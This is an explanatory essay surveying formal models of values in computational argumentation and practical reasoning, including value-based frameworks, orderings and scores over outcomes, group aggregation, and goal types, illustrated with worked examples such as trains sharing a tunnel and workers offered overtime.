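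Kim and colleagues call the sequence a, b, d, c, f a certifying path, and prove that searching for such paths is enough to decide subjective acceptance when at most two arguments share a value. The acceptance problems remain intractable under this limit, even with only a single attack between arguments of the same value, contrary to a conjecture by Paul Dunne. They can be solved in polynomial time if the arguments can also be split into two groups with attacks only between the groups.

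Evaluation is hard partly because arguments can share a value. In Dung's theory, a framework whose attacks form a tree is easy to evaluate, but Dunne showed that evaluation can become hard once three arguments share a value. Kim and colleagues therefore draw a graph that joins two arguments if one attacks the other or if they have the same value. If this graph has bounded treewidth, which means roughly that it is close to a tree, both problems can be solved in linear time.

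These are worst cases, and Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve few values, often only two. With two values, a program has only two rankings to check. A designer who adopts a long list of values from psychology can't assume that disputes will involve so few.

### Labels on moves between states

In the first version, somebody has to supply the arguments and their values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, generate the arguments from a transition system, where the function δ labels each transition +, − or = for each value. A + gives the agent an argument for its part in the joint action, and a − can give it an argument against. The program then collects the arguments in a value-based framework and evaluates them for an audience.

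Bench-Capon and Atkinson apply this to Trevor and Katie's journey to Paris. Each has an argument for the train, which promotes their own comfort, and one for the plane, which promotes their own speed. Travelling alone is boring, so there are two more arguments for travelling together, one by train and one by plane. Arguments that recommend incompatible journeys attack each other. To reach a joint decision, the program treats Trevor's comfort and Katie's comfort as separate values, and does the same for speed. Boredom is a single value, since either both are bored or neither is.

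| Katie's ranking | Trevor's ranking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort, avoiding boredom, speed | Avoiding boredom, speed, comfort | Both take the train |
| Comfort, avoiding boredom, speed | Speed, avoiding boredom, comfort | Katie takes the train and Trevor flies |
| Avoiding boredom, comfort, speed | Avoiding boredom, speed, comfort | Both take the train or both fly |

The last case has no unique answer because the two arguments about boredom carry the same value and attack each other. Bench-Capon and Atkinson suggest that Katie might see this and decide that comfort matters more to her after all. Her ranking would then result partly from the argument.

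### Does the definition fit the example?

The function δ can't produce the arguments in the example. The four joint actions connect the same two states, so δ has to give Trevor's speed the same sign however he travels. If that sign is +, Trevor has an argument for taking the train because it promotes speed. If it is =, he has no such argument for flying.

*Action-State Semantics for Practical Reasoning* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) points out that δ labels a move between states in the same way whichever joint action brings it about. The paper addresses this problem by letting a value attach either to the state an agent reaches or to the action the agent performs. An agent can then justify a walk round the block by its enjoyment of the sunshine, even if the walk achieves no goal.

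In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon instead keep δ and add a second function, ε, which takes a joint action and a value. In their example, Tom enjoys fishing and Dick does not. The pair end up with fish whichever of them fishes, but only Tom's fishing promotes pleasure. Later publications, including *States, goals and values*, return to δ alone.

The second function ignores the state, so it must give Tom's fishing the same label in a thunderstorm as on a fine afternoon. The two functions can also conflict. If Tom enjoys fishing but would be miserable to find the pond empty afterwards, he has one argument for fishing and another against it, both labelled with pleasure, so a ranking of values cannot place one above the other.

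A simpler repair is a single function that takes the current state, the joint action and the value. This loses no information, because the transition function τ already determines the next state from the current state and the joint action. Each of the four journeys to Paris can then have its own labels.

Describing the states more finely also works. Paris could have four arrival states, one for each combination of train and plane. But each state then has to record how the journey was made, so the number of states grows with the length of the journey. A single traveller who chooses between two means of transport on each of three legs could arrive in eight different states.

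Recording the means of travel in the state also changes which objections apply. One critical question is whether another action would have the same consequences. The train would no longer count as such an alternative to the plane, although it still achieves the same goal. Adding the action to the function avoids this problem and is closer to Bench-Capon and Atkinson's description of the case, in which the way the travellers make the transition matters, rather than the state they reach.

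### What an undefined value can and cannot do

Because any label can be a value, the same method can be applied to very different problems. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe a reconstruction of *Pierson v Post*, an 1805 New York case about who owned a hunted fox, in which the values include public benefit and legal clarity. In a medical system, the values are the concerns of separate agents, such as a drug's safety, efficacy and cost. Atkinson and Bench-Capon report attempts to take values from Schwartz or from Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but think that a list made for the problem often works better than a general one.

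If two people differ only in how they rank the values, the program can also identify which conclusions they both have to accept and which depend on the ranking.

However, a ranking of values can decide too much of a dispute. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) models a dispute in which one argument is that a customer negligently shared credentials. The values include customer protection, fairness and due diligence, which courts may rank differently. Under the ranking chosen for the example, three arguments defeat all their attackers because they are labelled with the top value. The paper notes that one can see which party is favoured before considering all the arguments. A litigant might find that worrying, since the ranking has largely decided a case that should be decided on its details.

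The underlying problem is that labels don't show how much of a value is at stake. In *From Contexts to Values*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) work out exactly which patterns of successful and failed attacks a set of labels can reproduce when each context can rank the values differently. One condition is that, within a context, all attacks from arguments with one value on arguments with another must succeed or fail together. Suppose a serious hazard should defeat the case for saving £10, but a trivial hazard should not defeat the case for saving £1 million. If the labels are "safety" and "cost", no single ranking gives both results.

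Sadowski and Chudziak also generated small frameworks at random. Labels and a ranking could reproduce 54.9% of those with three arguments and one context, but only 0.003% of those with five arguments and two contexts. Real disputes are not random, as they point out, so these percentages don't show how often the method would fail in practice, though the condition itself holds for any dispute.

A designer could replace "safety" with "serious safety" and "minor safety". But adding values increases the number of rankings to check and reduces the number of conclusions that all audiences have to accept. Another option is to use numbers. Atkinson and Bench-Capon mention in a footnote that δ and ε could return them. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* has one function for how far an agent thinks a proposition promotes or violates a value, and another for that agent's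 tolerance level for the value.

The limit of one value per argument is easier to remove. *Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2007) generalises the framework so that an argument can promote several values.

### Arguing about the labels

Neither version explains why a label is correct. The critical questions let an opponent deny that a move promotes a value, or claim that the move demotes it, but δ gives only a sign, without a reason. *States, goals and values* acknowledges this and replaces the function with rules that derive each label from what has changed.

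Verheij (2013), in *Arguments About Values*, makes the labels themselves open to argument. He translates the framework into DefLog, a logical language with two connectives. The sentence p → q means that p supports q, and p → ×q means that p attacks q. A sentence of either kind can itself be supported or attacked. For the journey to Paris, the translation would contain sentences like these:

- fly → ×train (the argument for flying attacks the argument for the train)
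- fly → speed, and train → comfort (each argument promotes its value)
- (comfort > speed) → ×(fly → ×train) (a preference for comfort blocks the attack)

Because "fly → speed" is now a sentence, Katie can attack it, for instance by pointing to the time they would spend at the airport. The dispute over fairness and tax cuts can be represented the same way, since each side can attack the other's claim about how the cut affects fairness. Modgil and Bench-Capon had earlier reached a similar result in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, using frameworks in which arguments can express preferences between other arguments.

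Verheij's example is the Dutch tax deduction for mortgage interest. A laissez-faire liberal argues that the deduction demotes a free housing market because it inflates prices. A supporter of the VVD, a liberal party that long defended the deduction, argues that it promotes low taxes for people with higher incomes. The same policy affects two values, which the original framework can't represent.

Verheij's example also wrongly represents the VVD supporter's preference for low taxes as an attack on the claim that the deduction demotes a free market. Caring more about taxes is not evidence that the housing market is free. The preference is a reason to keep the deduction despite its effect on the market, so it should block the attack on the policy, as it does in the translation above. If a ranking can overturn a label, the program permits the wishful thinking that Bench-Capon ruled out by ranking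 fact above every other value.

DefLog lets a program represent the reasons for a label, but it does not assess whether those reasons are good. In Verheij's example, one witness says that Peter shot George and another says that he did not. Without further information, DefLog leaves the matter undetermined. It would do the same if two politicians each gave a reason for their own view of what fairness requires.

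## Values as orderings and scores over outcomes

Some researchers define a value by how it orders outcomes, because a dispute over what fairness requires is usually a dispute over which outcomes are fairer, and a label alone contains no information about outcomes. In one version, a value is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better in a single respect. In another, it is a function that takes two states of the world and returns a number for how much better the second one is.

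### A value as an ordering

*Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, by van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues, represents a value as a "perspective" that orders the possible outcomes. Each perspective p has a relation ≤ₚ, where ω₁ ≤ₚ ω₂ means that outcome ω₂ is at least as good as outcome ω₁ from that perspective. The relation must be a preorder, which means that it is reflexive (every outcome is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if ω₂ is at least as good as ω₁, and ω₃ at least as good as ω₂, then ω₃ is at least as good as ω₁). A preorder allows ties and incomparable outcomes, where neither is at least as good as the other. The agent's overall preferences form another perspective, separate from the ones that represent its values.

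An outcome covers all the consequences of a decision that matter to the agent. These can include how pleasant the action was and what happened beforehand, so reaching Paris by train and reaching it by plane can be different outcomes. Outcomes have attributes, such as a house's price or neighbourhood, with exactly one entry for each. The simplest perspectives order outcomes by a single attribute. From the perspective of size, for example, the house with the larger floor area is better.

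Abstract values like comfort depend on several attributes, so van der Weide and colleagues connect perspectives by influence. Perspective p positively influences q, written p↑q, if outcomes that are better from p tend to be better from q. It negatively influences q, written p↓q, if those outcomes tend to be worse from q. Each link supports a defeasible argument, which holds unless something defeats it. If p↑q and ω₂ is better than ω₁ from p, then presumably ω₂ is also better from q. A chain of positive links gives a positive influence, and so do two negative links in a row. For example, a discount lowers the cost of a house and a higher cost makes the house less attractive, so a discount makes it more attractive.

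The main example is a buyer, α, who lives in a suburb and has just had a pay rise. A broker offers two houses, and α can also stay put.

| Option | Neighbourhood | Size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | Suburb | 60 m² | $0 |
| Buy downtown | Downtown | 50 m² | $220,000 |
| Buy in the village | Village | 100 m² | $190,000 |

α wants low costs, fun and comfort. Fun means having people around, so centrality↑fun. Comfort depends on quietness and size. Comparing the downtown house with staying gives α three arguments. The downtown house is more central, therefore more fun, therefore preferable. But staying is cheaper, and the suburb is quieter and so more comfortable.

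The program evaluates these arguments much as in a value-based framework, except that an argument can use several perspectives. When one argument attacks another, the program ignores the perspectives they share. The attack fails if α ranks one of the attacked argument's remaining perspectives above all of the attacker's remaining ones. Because α ranks costs first, then fun, then comfort, the argument from costs defeats the argument from fun, and α stays in the suburb.

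With this ranking, though, α will never buy a house. Staying costs nothing, so the argument from costs defeats the argument for buying any house, however large or cheap. Van der Weide and colleagues notice a similar problem when costs matter more than centrality, because a suburban house that is only $1 cheaper then beats one downtown. They suggest adding "distances" between the entries for an attribute, because an ordering doesn't record how far apart two outcomes are.

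### What two buyers mean by "fun"

A second buyer, β, has won the lottery and doesn't care about costs. For β, fun means being close to nature. Both buyers judge fun by the neighbourhood, but they rank the neighbourhoods differently.

α can defend a move downtown by pointing to the link from centrality to fun, and β can attack that link, for instance because central neighbourhoods are noisy. Verheij's DefLog allows the same kind of attack, but perspectives also require the chain of reasons to end in an attribute, which someone can look up.

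The definition leaves it unclear whether α and β share one value or have two. If fun is a single perspective, the buyers disagree about how it orders houses, and each can attack the other's claims. If each buyer has their own perspective, they value different things with the same name, and a program can only rank one perspective above the other. The second description seems right for the house buyers, since neither needs to be mistaken. The dispute over fairness and tax cuts is harder to describe this way, because each side thinks the other is wrong about what fairness requires. A designer who gives each side its own perspective in effect assumes that they aren't contradicting each other.

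Orderings also save work because the program can use them to calculate the function δ. This function needs an entry for every value and every pair of states, which is ten million entries for ten values and 1,000 states. An entry is + if the new state is better according to that value, − if it is worse, and 0 if the two states are tied. If the states are incomparable, δ has no entry.

### A value as a score

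*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) also treats values as preferences over states of the world, but it measures how strong the preferences are. For a given agent and value, the function Prf(s, s′) assigns a number from −1 to 1 to a pair of states s and s′. A positive number means that the agent prefers s′ to s with respect to that value, a negative number means that it prefers s, and 0 means that it prefers them equally.

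They illustrate this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the players accumulate points. In one of their versions of equality, inequality is the gap between the players' totals divided by the larger total, and Prf is the inequality before a move minus the inequality after it. If the players have 6 points each and the next round takes them to 6 and 15, inequality rises from 0 to 9/15, so Prf is −0.6. Scores like these could solve the $1 problem, because a trivial saving would score close to 0 and a large loss of centrality would score much further from 0.

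The definition requires only that each score lie between −1 and 1. Suppose that moving from state A to state B, from B to state C, and from C back to A each scores 0.5. The definition allows these scores, but an agent that acted on them would cycle through the states forever, treating every step as an improvement. If each step cost a little money, the agent would get steadily poorer. A preorder excludes this loop. If B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A, so returning to A can't be an improvement.

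None of the four functions that Sierra and colleagues offer for equality produces such a loop, because each gives a positive score only when a single quantity rises, such as equality or the player's own total. The sizes of the scores can still be inconsistent. One function divides the change in a player's total by the larger of the old and new totals. Going from 10 to 20 scores 0.5, going from 20 to 40 scores 0.5, and falling from 40 back to 10 scores −0.75. The round trip scores +0.25, although the player's total is the same at the end as at the start.

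Sierra and colleagues measure how well a norm serves a value by averaging scores over sequences of moves. In a world with losses as well as gains, a norm could score well by making people's wealth rise in small steps and then collapse in one. The problem doesn't arise in this game because totals never fall.

A designer can prevent both problems by giving each state one number per value and defining Prf as the difference between two states' numbers. The scores around any loop then add up to zero. However, this method excludes some values that people seem to have. Someone who loves variety might move from Paris to Rome, to Berlin, and back to Paris, and enjoy the change each time. No ordering of the three cities can represent this preference. Van der Weide and colleagues could handle it by including history in the outcome, so that Paris after Berlin differs from Paris at the start, but the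 agent would then have many more outcomes to order.

### Ranking and weighing several values

An agent with several values also needs a way to choose when they favour different actions. Morgan and Wyner cite six papers that use partial orders of values, which can leave some pairs unranked, and three that use total orders, which rank every pair. Other papers give each value a numerical weight. Kaci and van der Torre see a partial order as a stage in reasoning, in which an agent can leave two values unranked until it has to compare arguments that depend on them.

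Even a total order of values doesn't determine whether one important value outweighs two lesser ones. Suppose an agent ranks safety above comfort and comfort above speed. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, and so do weights of 4, 3 and 2. An action that serves only safety beats one that serves both comfort and speed under the first set of weights, but loses under the second. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) starts with a total order of moral values and derives a utility function for comparing whole sets of norms by the values they support.

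A similar ambiguity appears when an argument can serve more than one value. In Bench-Capon's framework, ranking education above enjoyment means preferring every argument for education to every argument for enjoyment. This can't work if one argument serves both, because the agent would have to prefer that argument to itself. Kaci and van der Torre therefore consider two weaker readings:

- At least one argument for education is preferable to every argument for enjoyment.
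- Every argument for education is preferable to at least one argument for enjoyment.

They apply the first of these to someone deciding whether to watch a football final the night before an exam. The person ranks education above enjoyment, health above short-term pleasure, and social values above being alone. The program places each argument as high as these preferences allow. The argument that there is an exam to prepare for ends up at the top. Another argument for education, that children must go to school because it gives them more options later, ends up at the bottom, below the arguments for watching the match. It ranks this low because the example also lists it under short-term pleasure, which has to rank below health. Without that second value, it would be at the top too. It seems wrong that an extra value in an argument's favour should lower its rank.

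### Values that cannot be compared

A ranking can have gaps because the agent hasn't decided how two values compare, or because neither value is more important and they aren't equally important either. A small improvement to one option can test whether two options are equal. If a train and a plane were equally good, taking £1 off the air fare should make the plane better. If the traveller still can't choose, the two weren't equal. A preorder can represent such gaps because it distinguishes ties from incomparable outcomes. Sierra and colleagues' function can't, because it assigns a number to every pair of states and uses 0 for a tie.

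In *Practical reasoning using values*, Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues (2019) accept that some values are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. In their example, a policy-maker wants to raise farmers' incomes. One plan subsidises fertiliser and then controls its use, which serves economic development, workers' well-being and environmental protection. The other modernises irrigation, which serves only economic development. The policy-maker ranks environmental protection above economic development and leaves all other pairs unranked.

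To choose a plan, the program has to extend this ranking from single values to sets of values. Teze and colleagues define several ways to do so. The strictest prefers a plan only if every value it serves is at least as important as every value that the other plan serves. The fertiliser plan fails, because workers' well-being is unranked against economic development. A more lenient criterion asks whether, for each value that the other plan serves, the preferred plan serves one at least as important, and serves something more important besides or something the other plan can't match. The fertiliser plan passes, because it serves economic development as well and adds environmental protection. (Teze and colleagues credit this result to a different criterion, but their definitions support this one.)

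Under the strict criterion, the fertiliser plan's benefit to workers counts against it, which is odd in the same way as the football example. If the plan did nothing for workers, it would satisfy the criterion and win.

Teze and colleagues also fill gaps in a ranking by arranging values in a tree, with general values above more specific ones. The agent may rank only siblings, which are values directly under the same parent, and the values below them inherit that ranking. In their example, environmental protection and social well-being are siblings, while economic development and workers' well-being are kinds of social well-being. An agent that ranks environmental protection above social well-being therefore also ranks it above economic development and workers' well-being. This avoids many separate judgements, but it can't represent someone who ranks workers' well-being first, environmental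 protection second and economic development third.

### The price of a common scale

Sierra and colleagues take a consequentialist view, on which the worth of a value lies in the outcomes of the actions that serve it. They concede in a footnote that this eventually commits them to commensurable values, though not to any particular way of combining them. Two of them, Noriega and Perelló-Moragues, also worked on the water-policy paper, which judges values by outcomes without assuming a common measure. The concession therefore seems larger than necessary, since an agent can judge outcomes separately under security and privacy without converting one into the other.

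With a common scale, the agent always gets an answer, and the answer can depend on how much of each value is at stake. But the choice of scale can decide the result. Suppose a new surveillance system scores 0.6 for security and −0.4 for privacy. The average is 0.1, so the agent installs it. Another designer might use a security scale that halves every score. This scale ranks outcomes by security in the same order, but the average becomes −0.05, so the agent rejects the system. Neither designer has made a mistake about security. To choose between their scales, someone has to decide how much security is worth a given loss of privacy, which the scores were supposed to determine.

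Averages also let a gain in one value make up for a loss in another. That may be right for comfort and speed, but a designer who thinks no gain in convenience can justify a death has to add a separate rule or choose a different function. Taking the lowest score would prevent such trade-offs, although it still requires treating −0.4 for privacy as worse than −0.3 for security. A function that always returns a number also can't represent the values as incomparable.

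### Combining values and agents

When several agents have to decide together, a program can combine their scores in two orders. It can combine each agent's scores across the values and then combine the results across agents, or it can start by combining the agents' scores for each value and then combine those results across values. Sierra and colleagues point out that the outcome can depend on the order.

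In an invented example, three councillors score a plan to close a road to cars under safety, equality and prosperity. The program combines scores by taking the median, the middle of the three.

| | Safety | Equality | Prosperity | Median for the councillor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Councillor 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Councillor 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Median for the value | 1 | −1 | −1 | |

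Taking the median for each councillor first gives 1, 1 and −1. The median of these is 1, so the council closes the road. Taking the median for each value first gives 1, −1 and −1 from the same opinions. The median of these is −1, so the road stays open.

With the arithmetic mean, both orders give −1/9. Sierra and colleagues mention this advantage and add that other averages would also be coherent, but the example shows that the median isn't. The mean can fail too if the agents weight the values differently. Suppose one agent cares only about safety, and scores a plan 1 for safety and −1 for equality. Another cares only about equality, and gives the reverse scores. If the program combines the values first, each agent's weighted score is 1, so the group strongly favours the plan. If it combines the agents first, the mean for each value is 0, so the group is indifferent, because averaging the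 scores has removed the information about which agent cared about which value.

Groups that use rankings instead of scores face a similar choice. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi, 2019) considers agents who share the same arguments and labels but rank the values differently. They can merge their rankings and work out which attacks succeed, or vote on each attack directly. Lisowski and colleagues compare this to the discursive dilemma, in which a group's votes on the premises of an argument can conflict with its vote on the conclusion.

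In one example, three experts discuss a ban on diesel cars. To merge the experts' rankings of four values, the program gives a value one point each time an expert ranks it above another value. Economic viability gets 7 points, social fairness 5, environmental responsibility 4 and infrastructure efficiency 2. A majority vote on the attacks happens to give the same result as the merged ranking.

A majority vote on which attacks succeed can produce a result that doesn't match any single ranking of values. Suppose that argument 1 attacks argument 2, 2 attacks 3, and 3 attacks 1, and that each argument has its own value. Three agents rank these values, from highest to lowest, as 3, 2, 1; 1, 3, 2; and 2, 1, 3. For each agent exactly one attack succeeds, and it is a different attack each time. Each attack therefore has only one supporter, so the majority rejects all three attacks and the group accepts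 all three arguments, even though no single ranking could make every attack fail. Lisowski and colleagues prove that every rule with a fixed quota of votes has this defect in some case.

Merging the rankings avoids that problem but is limited by a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved that if there are three or more values, and a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two values using only the agents' opinions about those two, then the rule must copy one agent's ranking. The points system avoids this result by dropping the second condition, so an expert who changes their mind about infrastructure can alter the group's ranking of fairness and the environment. Averaging scores also avoids it, because scores contain more information than rankings, but this method assumes that a score of 0.5 means the same for every agent.

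### Is a value a preference or a reason for one?

A more basic objection to defining values by preferences is that people often cite a value to explain a preference, and a preference can't be its own reason. Morgan and Wyner raise this problem with the example of someone who prefers apples to oranges because of the taste. The philosopher Mark Sagoff makes the related complaint that economists who analyse environmental policy treat people's ethical and aesthetic values as one more kind of preference to add to a cost-benefit calculation. A review of his book *Price Principle and the Environment* gives the example of people who want to save whales because of moral and aesthetic judgements, and don't expect the whales to make them better off.

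The best reply is to distinguish a value's ordering from the agent's overall preferences. Taste orders fruit by how good it tastes, while the agent's own perspective orders fruit by what the agent would choose overall. An apple can rank above an orange on taste but below it overall, perhaps because apples are expensive today. "Apples taste better" is then a reason to prefer apples, which the program represents by the link taste↑α, but other reasons can defeat it. If the ordering by taste depends on an attribute such as sweetness, the program can also rank a pear that it has never compared with anything.

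This reply works for van der Weide and colleagues because they build orderings from attributes. It works less well for a bare table of scores, which could record that the agent prefers apples with respect to taste without containing any information about how apples taste. Sierra and colleagues recognise that scores should depend on properties relevant to the value, such as equal pay and equal parental leave for equality between men and women, but they leave the general form of this dependence for future work.

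Their function also belongs to a particular agent, so it can't represent an agent that is mistaken about what equality requires. An idea that the philosopher Rabinowicz takes from Joshua Gert would allow for such mistakes. To call one thing better than another, on this view, is to say that people ought to prefer it, whether or not they do. Two things are "on a par" if it is permissible to prefer either to the other. This is one explanation of why a traveller who isn't confused might still be unable to rank two journeys. A designer could keep the same orderings but treat them as the preferences that a value requires. Asking users what they prefer would then be only a start, because their answers could be wrong.

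Someone who doubts that there are facts about what people ought to prefer may find this unattractive. But Lenman argues that even the most plausible subjectivist accounts, which base value on people's attitudes, don't base it on preferences alone.

Sagoff's complaint also applies to how groups combine scores. The review describes the mistake as measuring the force of a reason by how strongly people feel instead of by the merits of their arguments. Averaging scores from −1 to 1 can repeat this mistake, because an agent that reports −1 moves the result five times as far from zero as one that reports −0.2, whatever their reasons. If the scores come from attributes and links, the agents can at least challenge one another's reasons before the program combines the scores. Lenman would let the findings of a cost-benefit analysis inform political deliberation but not replace it, and a council could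 treat its average score the same way.

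## Goals and how they depend on values

An agent that can order outcomes by values such as comfort or fairness still needs a goal. In the 2007 model by Atkinson and Bench-Capon, which attaches value labels to transitions, a goal was a proposition that changed its truth value when the agent acted. *States, goals and values* explains why this was inadequate. A state in that model is a list of atomic facts, each true or false, so a goal can only be a fixed selection from the list. An agent can therefore meet a goal in only one way, although goals were separated from circumstances because different circumstances might satisfy the same goal. For example, lager, water and juice would all end the customer's thirst. The model also leaves nothing to argue about, because the list already shows whether the selected facts are true. Yet four of the seventeen critical questions concern goals, including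 whether the action will bring about the goal and whether there is another way to realise it.

Other researchers kept the older definition. In *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017), a goal is a set of facts paired with a number for how much the agent gains by achieving it. One example is the goal of organising a camp for survivors, which requires a secured area and a newly built shelter and is worth 18. An agent that housed the survivors in an empty school would not meet this goal. It also could not defend its choice by pointing out that the survivors were safe, because the goal includes the camp's value but not the reason the camp matters.

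### Goals as queries

The 2016 repair adds a set of definitions, Θ, to the facts. Each definition has the form head ← body. The head is a new term, and the body is a conjunction of facts, other defined terms, or negations of these. For example, two definitions cover the ways in which a person can live apart from their partner:

- separated ← I am in Australia ∧ my partner is in the UK
- separated ← I am in the UK ∧ my partner is in Australia

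The definitions and the facts of a state together form a logic program, and a goal is a query to that program. The query "separated" succeeds if the program can derive it from either definition. If the program can't derive it, the couple counts as not separated. This convention is called negation as failure.

People can dispute a definition in ways that they can't dispute a list of facts. For example, someone might object that a couple with homes at opposite ends of the UK are separated too. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that each agent could have its own Θ, but they leave this aside, so the agents in their examples share all their definitions. An opponent can also object that no state could satisfy a definition, however reasonable it looks. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of a regular quadrilateral whose edge is everywhere the same distance from its centre, which would be a square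 circle.

A second set of rules, Δ, replaces the function δ and links goals to values. Each rule has this form:

affects(value, current state, target state, sign) if the goal is true (or false) in the current state and true (or false) in the target state

The sign is + or −, and a final rule labels every other transition as neutral. A label now comes with a reason, namely that a particular condition has changed or stayed the same. Agents can hold different rules in Δ, and an opponent can attack a rule directly.

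### Four types of goal

Since a rule compares a condition before and after an action, there are four possibilities.

| Type | Before | After | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | False | True | Being in Paris |
| Remedy | True | False | Being thirsty |
| Maintenance | True | True | Having a partner |
| Avoidance | False | False | A train crash |

For the remedy type, the paper uses "goal" for two different things. In its prose, the customer's remedy goal is to slake a thirst, which the customer wants to do. In the formal definition, the goal γ is true before the action and false after it, so γ must be "thirsty", the condition the customer wants to end.

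Both versions describe the same change, but one of the critical questions works only with the first. When an opponent asks whether the action will bring about the goal, the objection succeeds if γ is false in the target state. If γ is "thirsty", the objection succeeds exactly when the lager has quenched the thirst. Avoidance goals have the same problem. If the goal is to avoid a train crash, the objection succeeds when no crash occurs. The question should instead be whether γ ends up with the truth value that its type requires.

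A designer could also manage with two types of goal, achievement and maintenance. The designer could reword a remedy goal as an achievement goal, because ending thirst is the same as achieving "not thirsty", and an avoidance goal as a maintenance goal, because avoiding a crash is the same as maintaining "no crash". Rewording can't turn a goal of changing something into a goal of keeping it as it is.

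Representing an agent's dislikes separately from its desires may still be useful. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) gives each event a desire-value, which measures how far the event implies the state the system wants, and an aversion-value, which measures how far it implies the opposite. An event that neither helps nor harms the agent can then score low on both, whereas a program with a single scale might confuse it with a harmful one.

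### Two trains and a tunnel

In the first of three examples in *States, goals and values*, two trains run on circular tracks that pass through the same narrow tunnel. Each train is either away from the tunnel, waiting to enter it, or inside it, and at each step it moves or idles. If both are inside, they crash. Both trains have the values Progress and Safety. Moving forward promotes Progress, and a crash demotes Safety.

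Suppose both trains are waiting and both rank Safety first. Each has an argument for entering the tunnel, because entering promotes Progress, but faces the objection that entering will demote Safety if the other train enters too. The objection defeats the argument, so both idle. This leaves them in the same state, so they idle again and never get through.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also give each train an argument that it should idle to promote Safety, but this argument does not follow from their rules. The only rule about Safety concerns crashes, so idling neither promotes nor demotes it. An argument for idling needs a negative version of the scheme, which recommends an action because it avoids demoting a value. The paper mentions this version but formally defines the scheme only for promoting values.

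Changing the eastbound train's rule for Progress can break the deadlock without changing either train's ranking. Under the new rule, entering the tunnel promotes Progress for the eastbound train only if the westbound train is away. The eastbound train therefore has no argument for entering while the westbound train is waiting. If the westbound train knows this, it can answer the objection about a crash and go first.

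This works only because the trains have different rules. If both used the cautious one, neither would have an argument for entering, and they would be stuck again. The cautious rule also stretches the meaning of "progress" to include safety. If the eastbound train entered while the other happened to idle, it would get round its track just as fast as if entering had been safe. But under the cautious rule, even a train that ranked Progress first would wait.

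### Shared values, different rules

In the next example, Mary and Jane each live with a partner in the UK, and each has been offered a job in Australia that would make her rich and famous, but her partner would stay behind. Mary and Jane agree on these facts, and both have the values Money, Relationship and Happiness. Suppose both also rank Happiness above Money.

Moving promotes Money for both Jane and Mary. It doesn't affect Relationship, because the rule for that value depends only on having a partner, and each would still have one. Their rules for Happiness differ. Being successful, meaning rich and famous, promotes Happiness for Jane. For Mary, living with her partner promotes it and living apart demotes it. Jane therefore takes the job and Mary turns it down.

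Because the rules are explicit, Mary can ask whether Jane will really be happy in a long-distance relationship, and Jane can ask whether Mary will regret giving up success. *Computational modelling of practical reasoning* separates matters that depend on the person, such as whether someone enjoys swimming, from matters open to debate, such as whether equality of outcome or equality of opportunity promotes fairness. Mary and Jane's case is closer to the swimming example, since each may be right about herself, but the questions are still worth asking because people can misjudge what will make them happy.

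If each convinces the other, both will accept that success promotes Happiness and that separation demotes it. Moving would then both promote and demote Happiness, so a ranking of values can't settle the matter. They need to rank the rules instead. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest using loss aversion, people's tendency to care more about avoiding losses than about making gains. A loss-averse agent puts maintenance and avoidance goals before achievement and remedy goals, so it stays. Mary could also apply this principle before consulting her ranking of values, and she would then stay even if she ranked Money above Happiness. However, the fact that people tend to choose this way doesn't make it a good way to choose, and a designer who adopts it favours the status quo, whatever that is.

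The rules for Mary are also hard to reconcile with the principle that an action promotes a value by changing something. She already lives with her partner, so staying changes nothing, yet it promotes her Happiness, whereas idling does not promote a train's Safety. Her rule about living together is unnecessary here because the rule about separation is enough to make her stay.

### Maximisers and satisficers

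People can also share a ranking but differ in how much of each value they want. A maximiser always wants more, while a satisficer doesn't care about getting more once a value reaches a threshold. Atkinson and Bench-Capon represent this with rules about quantities. Any rise in income promotes Money for a maximiser. For a satisficer, a rise promotes Money only if income was below the threshold beforehand, and a fall demotes it only if income is below the threshold afterwards. The rules for Leisure treat free time the same way.

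In their example, a worker earns 10 an hour for eight hours a day, which gives an income of 80 and 16 hours of free time. The employer offers a ninth hour, which would change these to 90 and 15. The table shows what four workers who all rank Money above Leisure do under some invented thresholds.

| Worker | Thresholds: income 75, free time 14 | Thresholds: income 75, free time 16 | Thresholds: income 85, free time 14 |
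|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises both | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Satisfices both | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| Maximises Money, satisfices Leisure | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Satisfices Money, maximises Leisure | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

In the first column, a worker who satisfices both values has no reason to accept the extra hour, because 80 is already enough. In the last column, the same worker is short of money and accepts it.

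The third worker's refusal in the middle column doesn't follow from the ranking. The ninth hour promotes Money and demotes Leisure, and this worker ranks Money higher, so they should accept. Atkinson and Bench-Capon get a refusal by assuming that nobody will promote one value, even a preferred one, if doing so takes them below a threshold they have already reached on another. This assumption is plausible, but it is a separate principle that overrides the ranking.

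The model also has the odd implication that lower pay can lead people to work longer hours. Take a worker who satisfices both values with the thresholds in the first column. If the employer cuts pay to 9 an hour, eight hours bring in only 72, so the worker now accepts a ninth hour and earns 81. A rise to 12 an hour would not persuade this worker to work more. It might even lead someone who satisfices Money and maximises Leisure to drop to seven hours, which would still bring in 84. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that this is probably why employers often pay a premium for overtime instead of raising the basic rate. They offer no wage data, so the example shows what the rules imply, not how workers behave.

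### Goals as levels of value

A satisficer's threshold is itself something to aim at, and some researchers define goals this way. Zurek and Mokkas (2021), in *Value-Based Reasoning in Autonomous Agents*, score each option from 0 up to, but not including, 1 for how far it promotes each value. They distinguish four kinds of goal:

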